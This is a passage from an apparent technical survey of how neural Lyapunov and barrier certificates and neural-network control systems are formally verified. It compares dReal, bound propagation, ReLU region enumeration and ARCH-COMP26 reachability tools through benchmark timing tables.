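On a box from 0 to w, interval arithmetic bounds this expression by w² − 0 = w², which is positive for every w. Splitting the box doesn't help, because one half still contains zero. On a box from a to b that excludes zero, the bound is roughly b² − 2a² for small values, so the solver can discard the box only if b is less than about 1.41 times a. The boxes must therefore shrink in proportion to their distance from the equilibrium. Covering the range from 0.5 down to 0.0001 takes about 25 boxes, and each further factor of ten takes about seven more. With several state variables, each step closer to the equilibrium requires a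 ring of boxes.

dReal's tolerance δ causes a second problem. With δ = 0.001, the margin in this example is smaller than δ when x is within about 0.03 of zero, so dReal may report a violation there even though none exists.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, avoid both problems by excluding a small ball around the equilibrium from the query. An interval-based SMT solver checks the remaining states. Inside the ball, they replace the system with its linear approximation, find a quadratic Lyapunov function for the approximation, and use the second derivatives of the dynamics to bound the effect of the neglected terms.

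This is easy to carry out for the one-neuron system. Its linear approximation is x' = −x/2. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the second derivative of x/2 − tanh(x) is at most 0.73 in size, and the rate of change of x² is then at most

−(1 − 0.73|x|)x².

This is negative everywhere in the range except at zero, so the solver only needs to check states beyond 0.5.

Two details weaken the method as a proof. Hu and colleagues estimate the largest second derivative by dense sampling, which can miss the true maximum, and they sample only within the excluded ball. With more than one state variable, a trajectory that enters the ball may briefly leave it, so the argument also needs a bound outside the ball. A guaranteed bound over a slightly larger ball would fix both problems. Hu and colleagues also report that the solver has most trouble just outside the ball, so they draw extra training samples there.

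Bound propagation also has difficulty near the equilibrium, because the Lyapunov condition has no margin there. Li and colleagues exclude a small level set, V(x) < c, from verification and prove that every trajectory from the larger level set enters the small one and stays in it. This is weaker than convergence to a point, but it may be enough in practice if c is small.

Barrier conditions often avoid this issue. In the car study, the starting set contained the equilibrium, and the query covered only states outside that set. In a control barrier function, the condition includes the term αB(x). At an equilibrium well inside the safe region, the dynamics term is zero and the condition reduces to αB(x) ≥ 0, which holds with a comfortable margin.

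### Training certificates that are easy to prove

Fossil and many similar tools alternate between training a network and verifying it, so their total time depends on the number of cycles as well as the time for each one. The loop is the same as in the car study, except that network training replaces the linear program.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, by Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, combines training and verification. Its loss uses guaranteed bounds over entire sets of states, where an ordinary loss measures errors at individual states. The loss adds up how far these bounds are from proving each of the three barrier conditions, so when it reaches zero, all three are proven and training ends.

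The third condition takes the most work because it concerns the set of states where B is zero, which changes whenever the weights change. At every training step, the method splits the state space, discards the parts where B can't be zero, and encloses the rest in zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat faces. It then bounds the rate of change of B on each zonotope.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared this with Fossil and with SynNBC, another tool that alternates training and verification, on 13 benchmarks with ten random initialisations each. The table gives mean times for finding and proving a certificate. The hidden neuron counts are for the set-based certificates, and "none" means the network has a single linear layer.

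| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Set-based (s) | Fossil (s) | Fossil cycles | SynNBC (s) | SynNBC cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | none | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | – | – |
| Two Barriers | 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Peruffo 4D | 4 | none | 0.5 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Peruffo 6D | 6 | none | 3.1 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Peruffo 8D | 8 | none | 1.0 | 47.7 | 17.4 | 25.6 | 3.3 |
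| Darboux | 2 | 8 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 8.3 | – | – |
| Polynomial | 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Exponential | 2 | 5, 5 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | – | – |
| Ratschan (four versions) | 3 to 9 | none | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 1.0 | – | – |

Set-based training succeeded in every run. Fossil failed in two of ten runs on Peruffo 8D and one on Darboux, in addition to the three failures on Peruffo 6D mentioned earlier. SynNBC handles only polynomial dynamics with one starting set and one unsafe set, and it solved five of the benchmarks. Its reported 6.3 cycles on Peruffo 6D are probably a copying error, since the cycle count and its standard deviation are identical to those for the time.

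Fossil's running time depends largely on how many cycles it needs. It needed 17.4 cycles on average for its slowest benchmark and close to one for most of the fast ones. The number also varies greatly between initialisations. On Peruffo 6D, the standard deviation was 10.4 cycles, almost as large as the mean.

Fossil was faster on four of the 13 benchmarks, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently slower. It ran on a different laptop, which they consider the more powerful of the two. Their method beats Fossil most clearly when the certificate is very simple. In eight benchmarks, including all those with more than three state variables, the certificate has no activation function. It is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, so its gradient is the same everywhere. On the other five, whose certificates have hidden neurons, Fossil was faster on three and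 nearly as fast on Darboux.

Adding neurons that the problem doesn't need can slow training and make it fail more often. On Peruffo 4D, with one fixed setting for the splitting, the linear certificate took 0.6 seconds and always succeeded. With a hidden layer of eight neurons, training took 47 seconds and succeeded in only four of ten runs. The Exponential benchmark had the opposite problem, and no linear certificate worked there under any setting.

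Three of these benchmarks, Darboux, Exponential and Polynomial, have the same equations of motion as Darboux, Barrier 2 and Barrier 3 in the dReal comparison. For Exponential and Polynomial, Fossil found and proved certificates in 0.1 and 1.0 seconds, whereas dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds only to check the networks with two layers of 64. On Darboux, Fossil's successful runs took 5.7 seconds on average, whereas dReal timed out on the network with 512 hidden neurons. The comparison is loose because the barrier conditions and most of the unsafe sets differ, but the gap is so large that the size and shape of the certificate probably account for most of it.

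A small certificate is enough to separate given starting states from given unsafe states, but a large one can be worth the extra computation when the goal is to make the safe region as large as possible. Vertovec and colleagues had this goal, and on Darboux their network of 512 hidden neurons certified a larger region than earlier work had.

Training on bounds also works for systems with random disturbances, where the conditions include second derivatives. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) divide the state space into cells, regularly split the cells with the worst bounds, and merge neighbouring cells to limit their number. They can also train the controller and the certificate together, so that the controller learns behaviour that is easier to certify. The method is practical up to about five state variables. For systems with up to ten, they use random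 sampling to show with high confidence that the conditions hold except on a small set of states.

### What SMT solvers still do well

The slow dReal times come from large certificates. On small ones, an SMT solver is often fast enough, and it is easier to apply to a new problem. A bound-propagation tool needs a linear bound for every operation in the formula. α,β-CROWN has these for many operations, including sines, exponentials and the common activation functions, but someone has to derive and program a bound for any other.

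Generality matters because safety is only one possible requirement. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes certificates for reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and for visiting a region repeatedly. Each certificate has its own inequalities. In his approach, a trained network becomes a proof once SMT queries that use the full system model confirm that it satisfies them. For polynomial systems, solvers such as Z3 can cover an unbounded state space, which interval methods can't.

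The gap in generality between dReal and α,β-CROWN has narrowed, since α,β-CROWN now accepts conditions joined by "and" and "or". Li and colleagues expect it to handle many of the problems that dReal can, at larger sizes. dReal keeps one theoretical advantage, because its tolerance guarantees that it will eventually return an answer.

SMT solvers also return a candidate counterexample when a proof fails, and tools like Fossil depend on these to improve the next certificate. Bound-propagation tools can find counterexamples too, by gradient descent or from the opposite bounds. With dReal, the candidate may be spurious because of the tolerance δ, and Kong, Escobar and colleagues warn that spurious counterexamples can add training cycles. Checking candidates takes little computation, though. Hu and colleagues sample states around the box that the solver returns, evaluate the condition at each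 one, and add only the real violations to the training set.

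## Counting the linear regions of ReLU barrier functions

The tanh barrier functions that dReal had great difficulty verifying have a gradient that changes from state to state. With ReLU neurons, the gradient is constant within each linear region of the state space and changes only at the boundaries. A verifier can list these regions and check them one by one, so its running time depends mainly on how many there are.

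### Checking one region at a time

A ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer switches between off and on where its input w · x + c is zero. These points form a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two state variables and a plane when there are three. The hyperplanes cut the state space into pieces called linear regions. Inside each region, every neuron stays on or stays off, so the network is a single linear function plus a constant. Two neighbouring regions can have the same linear function, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that this is rare enough to make little difference to the count.

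Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give a small example:

B(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

Four ReLU neurons can compute B(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). B is positive on the safe side, as in the earlier control barrier functions, so the safe set is a diamond around the origin. The linear regions are the four quadrants. In the top right quadrant, B = 1 − x₁ − x₂, so its gradient is (−1, −1) throughout that quadrant.

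Suppose the closed loop is x₁' = −x₁ and x₂' = −x₂. In the top right quadrant, B changes at the rate x₁ + x₂, which equals 1 along the whole edge of the diamond. The other three edges give the same result by symmetry, so four short checks prove that no trajectory leaves the diamond.

In any linear region, B has the form w · x + b, and the verifier has to show that

w · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever w · x + b = 0.

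The network now appears in this formula only through w, b and the edges of the region. If the dynamics are also linear, the check is a linear program. Regions that the surface B = 0 doesn't touch need no check.

The number of regions depends only on the network, whereas the number of boxes in dReal grows as the margin shrinks. A small margin can still slow down the check inside a region if the dynamics are nonlinear. If the controller were also a ReLU network, its hyperplanes would divide the regions further, but none of the studies below includes a neural controller.

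### The count for one hidden layer

With two state variables, we can count the regions by drawing the lines one at a time. The k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once. The crossings divide it into at most k pieces, and each piece cuts one existing region in two. Starting from one region, n lines therefore give at most

1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2.

*A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) extends this argument to any number of inputs, because a new hyperplane always adds as many regions as it cuts in two. For n neurons and d inputs, the maximum is

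C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020) derives the same formula, and *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, traces it to work by Zaslavsky in 1975.

| Hidden neurons | 2 state variables | 3 state variables | 6 state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
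| 10 | 56 | 176 | 848 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 | 1.27 billion |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | 167 million | 1.4 quadrillion |

When n is much larger than d, the sum is close to n^d / d!. For a fixed number of state variables, the count therefore grows polynomially with the number of neurons, with the number of state variables as the exponent. Ten times as many neurons means about 100 times as many regions with two state variables, but about a million times as many with six. This polynomial growth is consistent with the NP-completeness of the general problem, where the number of inputs can also grow.

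Nearly every network with one hidden layer has the maximum number of linear regions over the whole state space. Hanin and Rolnick note that hyperplanes with random positions almost always produce this maximum. The diamond is an exception, with 4 regions instead of the 11 possible for four neurons, because its neurons' boundaries lie on only two lines.

The verifier needs to check only the regions along the surface B = 0, which has one dimension fewer than the state space. If the surface were flat, the hyperplanes would cut it into at most as many pieces as the formula gives with d − 1 in place of d. For 100 neurons, that is 101 pieces with two state variables and about 79 million with six. A curved surface can cross the same hyperplane more than once, so these counts are estimates, not upper bounds.

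### Depth and training

A neuron in the second layer receives a piecewise linear input, so the surface on which it switches bends wherever it crosses a hyperplane from the first layer. A bent surface can pass through many more regions than a flat one. Each layer can split an existing region into at most as many pieces as a single layer of the same size can split the whole input space. With two inputs, a layer of 32 neurons makes up to 529 regions, so three such layers make at most 529³, or about 148 million. A single layer with all 96 neurons makes at most 4,657.

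*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites an upper bound on the number of regions that grows like n^(Ld) for L layers of n neurons. The maximum number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates a 2014 construction that achieves this growth with carefully chosen weights.

Trained networks seem to stay far below these limits. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for random weights and under some conditions on gradients and biases, the average number of regions per unit volume is at most proportional to

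(number of neurons)^d / d!,

whatever the depth. To create many regions, a neuron's input has to cross zero again and again. That requires steep slopes or precise coordination between neurons, and random weights rarely produce either.

They also trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task for which many regions should help. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The networks had close to this many before training, and training increased the count by no more than a small factor. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since training could in principle make the gradients much steeper.

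### The first exact method

The same pattern appears in the barrier functions that Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues verified in 2023. The next table gives their results for an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, a system with three state variables. Enumeration means finding all the regions along the surface B = 0.

| Hidden neurons in total | Regions, one layer | Regions, two layers | Enumeration, one layer (s) | Enumeration, two layers (s) |
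|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 436 | 467 | 7 | 19 |
| 64 | 1,645 | 1,324 | 19 | 219 |
| 96 | 3,943 | 3,754 | 59 | 3,198 |
| 128 | 5,695 | 6,545 | 170 | 11,730 |

For a given number of neurons, networks with one layer and two layers have similar numbers of regions. All eight counts are between 64 and 88 percent of the estimate for a flat surface. But enumeration took 69 times as long for two layers of 64 neurons as for one layer of 128.

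The likely reason is how the method finds regions. It divides the state space into boxes, keeps those that may contain part of the surface, and uses interval arithmetic to find the neurons that could be either on or off in each box. It then tests the possible on/off combinations with linear programs. Interval bounds are looser in the second layer, so more neurons remain undetermined, and each one doubles the number of combinations.

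The method also has to check the corners where regions meet, because it leaves the choice of control open. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues illustrate this with the diamond and a different system, x₁' = x₁ + u and x₂' = −x₁ + 5x₂. B doesn't fall on the upper right edge if u ≤ −5x₂, or on the upper left edge if u ≥ 5x₂ − 2x₁. Each condition can be met separately, but both apply at the top corner, where u would have to be at most −5 and at least 5. No control can keep the system inside the diamond from that corner, because x₂ rises there whatever u is.

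Even so, the method was much faster than SMT solving. For Darboux, the test system with two state variables, the SMT solver dReal verified a ReLU network with 32 neurons in 1.3 seconds but didn't finish one with 64 in three hours. The exact method took two seconds on the larger network. Its largest case was a spacecraft with six state variables and a barrier function with three layers of 32 neurons. That network had 207,405 regions along the surface, and verification took almost four hours.

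### A condition without corner checks

If the controller is already fixed, the corners need no separate check. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, proved that the set B ≥ 0 keeps all its trajectories if and only if

w · f(x) ≥ 0

at every point of the surface B = 0 in every region that contains a full piece of it. A full piece is a line segment in two dimensions and a flat patch in three. The verifier can skip regions that the surface touches only at a corner. The result assumes that B is zero only on the boundary of the safe set.

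With a fixed controller, the system moves in a single direction f(x) at each state. A corner belongs to all the regions that meet there, so checking each region individually already covers the corner. The 2023 method considers every combination of these regions, up to 1,023 for ten regions.

Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, one point that violates it proves the certificate wrong. The algorithm finds the regions by following the surface:

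1. Pick one state where B is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halve the segment between them until it is very short.
2. Find a region near this segment that contains a full piece of the surface.
3. For each face of the region, use a linear program to test whether the surface crosses it.
4. Wherever it does, add the neighbouring regions that contain a full piece, and repeat step 3 for each new region.
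5. Stop when no new regions appear.

This finds every relevant region as long as the surface is connected. The algorithm then minimises w · f(x) over the piece of surface inside each region. A negative value refutes the certificate. If no value is negative and the dynamics are nonlinear, dReal has to confirm the result, because the optimiser may have missed the true minimum.

### Where the time goes

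Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates on four systems, proving 17 and refuting 7. The table shows ten of the 24. The optimisation and dReal columns cover only the condition on w · f(x), and a dash means dReal was not needed.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Regions | Enumeration (s) | Optimisation (s) | dReal (s) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 48 | 3.6 | 0.02 | 0.07 | proved |
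| Arch3 | 2 | 128 | 188 | 205 | 0.12 | – | refuted |
| Arch3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 206 | 215 | 0.15 | 1.1 | proved |
| Complex | 3 | 96 | 2,584 | 416 | 1.8 | 18 | proved |
| Complex | 3 | 96, 96 | 15,558 | 18,506 | 33 | 436 | proved |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | 8,762 | 9,913 | 5.9 | – | proved |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24, 24 | 11,522 | 22,561 | 10 | – | refuted |
| Decay | 6 | 8, 8 | 687 | 46 | 0.5 | 183 | proved |
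| Decay | 6 | 20 | 7,087 | 18,602 | 4.3 | 725 | proved |
| Decay | 6 | 12, 12 | 7,728 | 31,100 | 13 | – | refuted |

All 24 runs together took about 30 hours, 97 percent of it spent on enumeration. Five of the certificates took 95 percent of the total time. The number of state variables affects the running time far more than the number of neurons. A network of 24 neurons with six state variables took 8.6 hours, while a network of 128 neurons with two state variables took less than four minutes.

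Enumeration time also grew faster than the number of regions. Between the smallest and largest two-layer networks for Decay, the number of regions grew 11-fold and enumeration time grew 670-fold. Ren and colleagues don't explain why each region took so much longer. One possible cause is that the linear program in step 3 can return a point where several neurons are exactly at zero, and the algorithm then has to test every combination of their states.

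An easy improvement would be to check each region as soon as the algorithm finds it. For the 24-neuron Decay network, the algorithm spent 8.6 hours listing regions and then 13 seconds on the optimisation that refuted the certificate. Checking regions along the way could have ended the search much earlier, though verifying a valid certificate would take as long as before. Parallel computing could help in both cases. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses parallel enumeration to certify Lyapunov stability exactly for deep ReLU networks.

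Where both were needed, dReal always took longer than the optimiser. It took between 3 and 14 times as long for Arch3 and Complex, but about 170 and 390 times as long for the two Decay certificates. In Decay, each component of the motion depends on all six state variables, which probably makes the interval bounds loose and forces dReal to split more. dReal's task is also harder, since it must rule out a negative value everywhere.

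The smallest Decay network is the one clear exception to the pattern that enumerating regions takes most of the time. Listing its 687 regions took 46 seconds, while checking the main condition with dReal took 183 seconds and checking the starting and unsafe sets took another 117. The nonlinear checks can take most of the time when there are few regions and many state variables.

Ren and colleagues also ran the 2023 method on the same certificates. It proved five, was inconclusive on 13 and ran out of memory on six. It was faster in only one of the 18 runs it completed, by about 3 percent.

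### Training for fewer regions

If enumeration takes most of the time, a network with fewer regions along the surface should be quicker to verify. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, add a term to the training loss that encourages this. A direct count of regions would be useless for training, because it doesn't change smoothly with the weights. They therefore replace each neuron's on-or-off state with a smooth function of its input z,

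1 / (1 + e^(−kz)),

which is close to 0 when the neuron is clearly off and close to 1 when it is clearly on. During training, they take the sample states where B is close to zero, sort them into clusters, and penalise differences between the neuron states of samples in the same cluster. Clustering allows distant parts of the surface to use different neurons.

The next table shows the effect for the aircraft and the spacecraft. The last two columns give the number of regions along the surface for penalty weights of 10 and 50.

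| System | State variables | Hidden layers | No penalty | Weight 10 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 3 | 2 of 16 | 116 | 111 | 98 |
| Aircraft | 3 | 4 of 8 | 40 | 36 | 13 |
| Aircraft | 3 | 4 of 16 | 156 | 147 | 64 |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 2 of 8 | 2,868 | 1,559 | 418 |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 of 8 | 6,371 | 3,055 | 627 |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 2 of 16 | – | 68,783 | 13,930 |

The reduction ranges from 16 percent to a factor of ten and is largest for the spacecraft. At weight 50, the certified region stayed within about 6 percent of its size without the penalty wherever a comparison was possible. A larger k makes the smooth function match the true on-or-off state more closely. In one test, raising k from 4 to 8 reduced the number of regions from 3,265 to 1,984, but only one of three training runs then produced a valid certificate.

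SEEV also has a faster verifier. Like the 2025 method, it follows the surface from region to region, switching one neuron at a time. It tries simple sufficient conditions first and solves the full nonlinear problem only where they fail. On the spacecraft network with four layers of 8 neurons, it took 60 seconds, compared with 299 for the 2023 method. On a system with eight state variables and a network with four layers of 16 neurons, it took 22 seconds, while the 2023 method didn't finish within three hours.

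The largest reported speed-up is harder to interpret. For the Darboux network with two layers of 512 neurons, SEEV took 3.3 seconds and the 2023 method took 631. The new network had only 15 regions along the surface, while the network of the same shape in the 2023 study had 1,150 and took 620 seconds. Because 631 seconds is so close to 620, it may have been measured on a network like the older one. The comparison is fairer for the aircraft network with one layer of 128 neurons, because it had 5,778 regions and its 2023 counterpart had 5,695. SEEV took 21 seconds on that network and the 2023 method took 207, so SEEV was about ten times faster.

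Zhang, Qin and colleagues don't time the same architecture with and without the penalty, but their figures can be used to estimate its effect. The 60-second spacecraft run covered 4,918 regions, or about 12 milliseconds per region. At that rate, 6,371 regions would take 78 seconds and 627 would take 8. For the spacecraft network with two layers of 16, verification finished with the penalty. Without it, the network had so many regions that verification timed out.

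## Twelve closed-loop benchmarks in the 2026 ARCH competition

The neural barrier functions in the last two sections certified systems without neural controllers. A yearly competition instead tests tools on systems that a neural network controls, and these tools need no certificate. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), published in July, gives the latest results. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. Each tool spent about half of its total time or more on a single problem, which was different for each tool.

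ARCH stands for Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems, the workshop that hosts the competition. The organisers don't rank the tools. Each team tunes its own tool for each benchmark, and the published times don't include the time spent tuning.

### Following a set of states through time

None of the four tools is an SMT solver. They compute reachable sets, meaning all the states that the closed loop can reach within a given time. In these benchmarks, the controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action constant until the next reading. For each interval, a tool does the following:

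1. Take a set that contains every state the system could be in.
2. Enclose all the actions that the network could return for those states.
3. Enclose the plant's motion over the interval under all those actions, and compare it with the unsafe states.
4. Start the next interval from the set at the end of this one.

If the enclosure never touches an unsafe state, the tool has verified the property. This corresponds to UNSAT, but it covers only a limited span of simulated time, between 0.4 and 40 seconds in these benchmarks. A barrier certificate has no such limit. Reachable sets can also show that the system reaches a goal, if the whole enclosure lies inside the goal at the required time.

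If the enclosure touches an unsafe state, the system may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too large, so the result is "unknown". To prove a property false, a tool needs an actual violation. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one of them breaks the property, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds, because an ordinary simulation is not a proof. Violations were quick to find here. False properties took 1.5 percent of CORA's total time and less than 0.3 percent of the total time of two other tools, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach.

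### Why the tools split the starting set

Any excess in one enclosure becomes part of the starting set for the next step, so the excess can grow quickly, as a small invented example shows. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1 and changes by x → x + u at each step, with the controller u = −x/2. The state then halves at every step.

A tool that bounds x and u separately, as interval arithmetic does, computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and x + u between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed range has grown by half even though the true range has halved. After ten steps, the computed range is ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

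Splitting the starting set helps because each piece begins narrower. Every piece still becomes 1.5 times as wide at each step, so the number of pieces needed also grows by a factor of 1.5 with each step. Proving that x is within 0.1 of zero takes about 580 pieces after 10 steps and about 33,000 after 20 steps. With several state variables, the tool may have to split the set along several axes.

If the tool instead keeps u as a linear function of x, then x + u is exactly x/2, and one piece is enough. Real networks and plants are not linear, so some error always remains, and the tools differ in how much of the relationship they keep:

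- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) explains that the set of a network's possible outputs often has a complicated shape, which a convex set encloses too loosely.
- CROWN-Reach bounds the network by linear bound propagation, as α,β-CROWN does. It combines these bounds with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials with an interval added to cover the error.
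- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, point out that converting between the two loses dependencies in every control cycle, and they designed JuliaReach's algorithm to deal with this problem.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes, with linear bounds for the network. It assumes that the controller acts continuously, so it solves slightly different problems from the other three.

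The next table lists some of the splits the teams used. In the double pendulum, the controller must keep two linked rods within limits. In TORA, a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. In the navigation benchmark, a robot drives around an obstacle.

| Benchmark | Tool | Pieces | Total time (s) | Time divided by pieces (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 | 3,466 | 3.4 |
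| Navigation, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | 40 × 16 = 640 | 135 | 0.2 |
| Navigation, robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 = 25 | 22 | 0.9 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 | 67 | 0.3 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 | 825 | 11.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 | 66 | 0.3 |

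CROWN-Reach works on many pieces in parallel, so the last column understates the computation each piece takes. A tool can use a few precise pieces or many rough ones. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach used a third as many pieces as CROWN-Reach but took 12 times as long. The JuliaReach team chose a much stricter error tolerance there, 10⁻⁹ instead of the 0.03 they used for TORA.

### One problem takes most of the time

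Several benchmarks have more than one controller or starting condition, so the 12 benchmarks contain more than 12 instances. The next table gives each tool's total time over all the instances Sasaki and colleagues list for it, including those that ended in "unknown".

| Tool | Instances | Total (s) | Median (s) | Slowest instance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 825 | 4.1 | Navigation, standard controller | 50% |
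| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 3,739 | 2.9 | Quadrotor | 93% |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 936 | 1.9 | Double pendulum, less robust controller | 88% |
| immrax | 6 | 34 | 0.1 | Navigation, robust controller | 97% |

CORA's time is the least concentrated. Its second slowest instance, CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, took 227 seconds. CartPole and the navigation instance together account for 77 percent of CORA's total time.

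A problem that is slow for one tool can be quick for another:

| Instance | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA (s) | CROWN-Reach (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown |
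| Double pendulum, less robust | 4 | not stated | 20 | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |

CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to verify the quadrotor, and CORA did it about 100 times faster. But CORA couldn't verify the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute. How hard a problem is therefore depends on the tool used to verify it.

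The number of neurons explains little of the variation in verification time. The unicycle's controller has 500 hidden neurons, and all three tools verified it in about ten seconds or less. The controllers for attitude control and the quadrotor have the same hidden layers, yet CROWN-Reach took about 1,100 times as long on the quadrotor. The quadrotor has twice as many state variables, and six of them start in ranges of width 0.8, compared with 0.01 for all six in attitude control.

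JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only from a starting set one hundredth as wide along each of those six axes, and so with a trillionth of the original volume. Covering the full set with pieces of this size would take about 300,000 years at ten seconds each, although larger pieces might also have worked.

The same 12 benchmarks were run on the same hardware in 2025. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes that round, which also included a fifth tool, NNV. JuliaReach has since become two to four times faster on several benchmarks, after its developers rewrote part of the code. Its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and on TORA from 232 seconds to 66. But the sets of verified, falsified and unknown instances are essentially the same as before, since a constant speed-up does little when the enclosure is too loose.

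The VerticalCAS benchmark is a closed-loop relative of the collision-avoidance networks discussed earlier. It uses nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, to advise a pilot to climb or descend. Tools must verify that the aircraft stays out of a near-collision zone for ten seconds. The pilot can choose among several accelerations in response to most advisories, but CORA and CROWN-Reach consider only two fixed rules, always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closest to the other aircraft.

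With the middle acceleration, the tools verified two of the four initial climb rates and found violations for the other two. With the closest approach, they verified only one. Every run took less than 0.4 seconds. The verified cases don't cover a pilot who mixes accelerations, which the full property would require.

### Two navigation controllers of the same size

The navigation benchmark is the closest the competition comes to a controlled experiment, because its two controllers differ only in their training. A robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3). For six seconds it must avoid a square obstacle that lies between it and the origin, and it must finish near the origin. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and the plant, starting set and property are the same for both.

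CORA took 411.6 seconds for the standard controller, about 180 times as long as the 2.3 seconds it took for the robust one. It had to split the starting set repeatedly for the standard controller. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one, but its time differed by only a factor of six, probably because it handles large batches efficiently. JuliaReach verified the robust controller in 7.6 seconds but could not verify the standard one.

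The standard controller comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to earn more reward in simulated runs. The robust one comes from a method that Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. During training, their method surrounds each state with a small box and encloses all the actions that the network could return for states in that box. The training objective rewards good actions and penalises the size of this enclosure. In its simpler form, the penalty is proportional to

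ln(width of the set of actions),

summed over the action's components. The network learns to respond similarly to similar states, and the enclosure itself becomes tighter.

The invented example above shows why this makes verification easier. If the gentler controller u = −x/10 replaces u = −x/2, bounding x and u separately makes each piece 1.1 times as wide per step instead of 1.5 times. Over ten steps, each piece grows by a factor of 2.6 instead of 58, so a proof with the same allowance for error needs about 22 times fewer pieces.

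In the example, however, the gentler controller brings the state only to 0.35 of its starting value in ten steps, while the stronger one brings it to 0.001. Wendl and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on a simple quadrotor, where their most robust controller reached its goal more slowly than the ordinary one. Set-based training also takes longer. With its faster version, ten rounds of training on the navigation task took 4.4 seconds instead of 2.4, but the extra 2 seconds is little compared with the 409 seconds that CORA saved.

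Wendl and colleagues also trained controllers against simulated attacks, which search for the worst small change to the measured state. These controllers did well against the attacks used in training, but their guaranteed performance was no better than ordinary controllers'. An attack tests one point at a time, so training against it does not directly shrink the sets that a verifier must propagate.

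Their own CORA timings for the navigation task are close to those from the competition, at 423 seconds for the standard controller and 2.0 seconds for the robust one. They also tested NNV, which took 1,903 seconds on the robust controller and could not verify the standard one. The robust controller was therefore easier to verify with both tools, but how much easier is less certain because, as in the car study, there is only one network of each kind.

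### Size limits and unsolved problems

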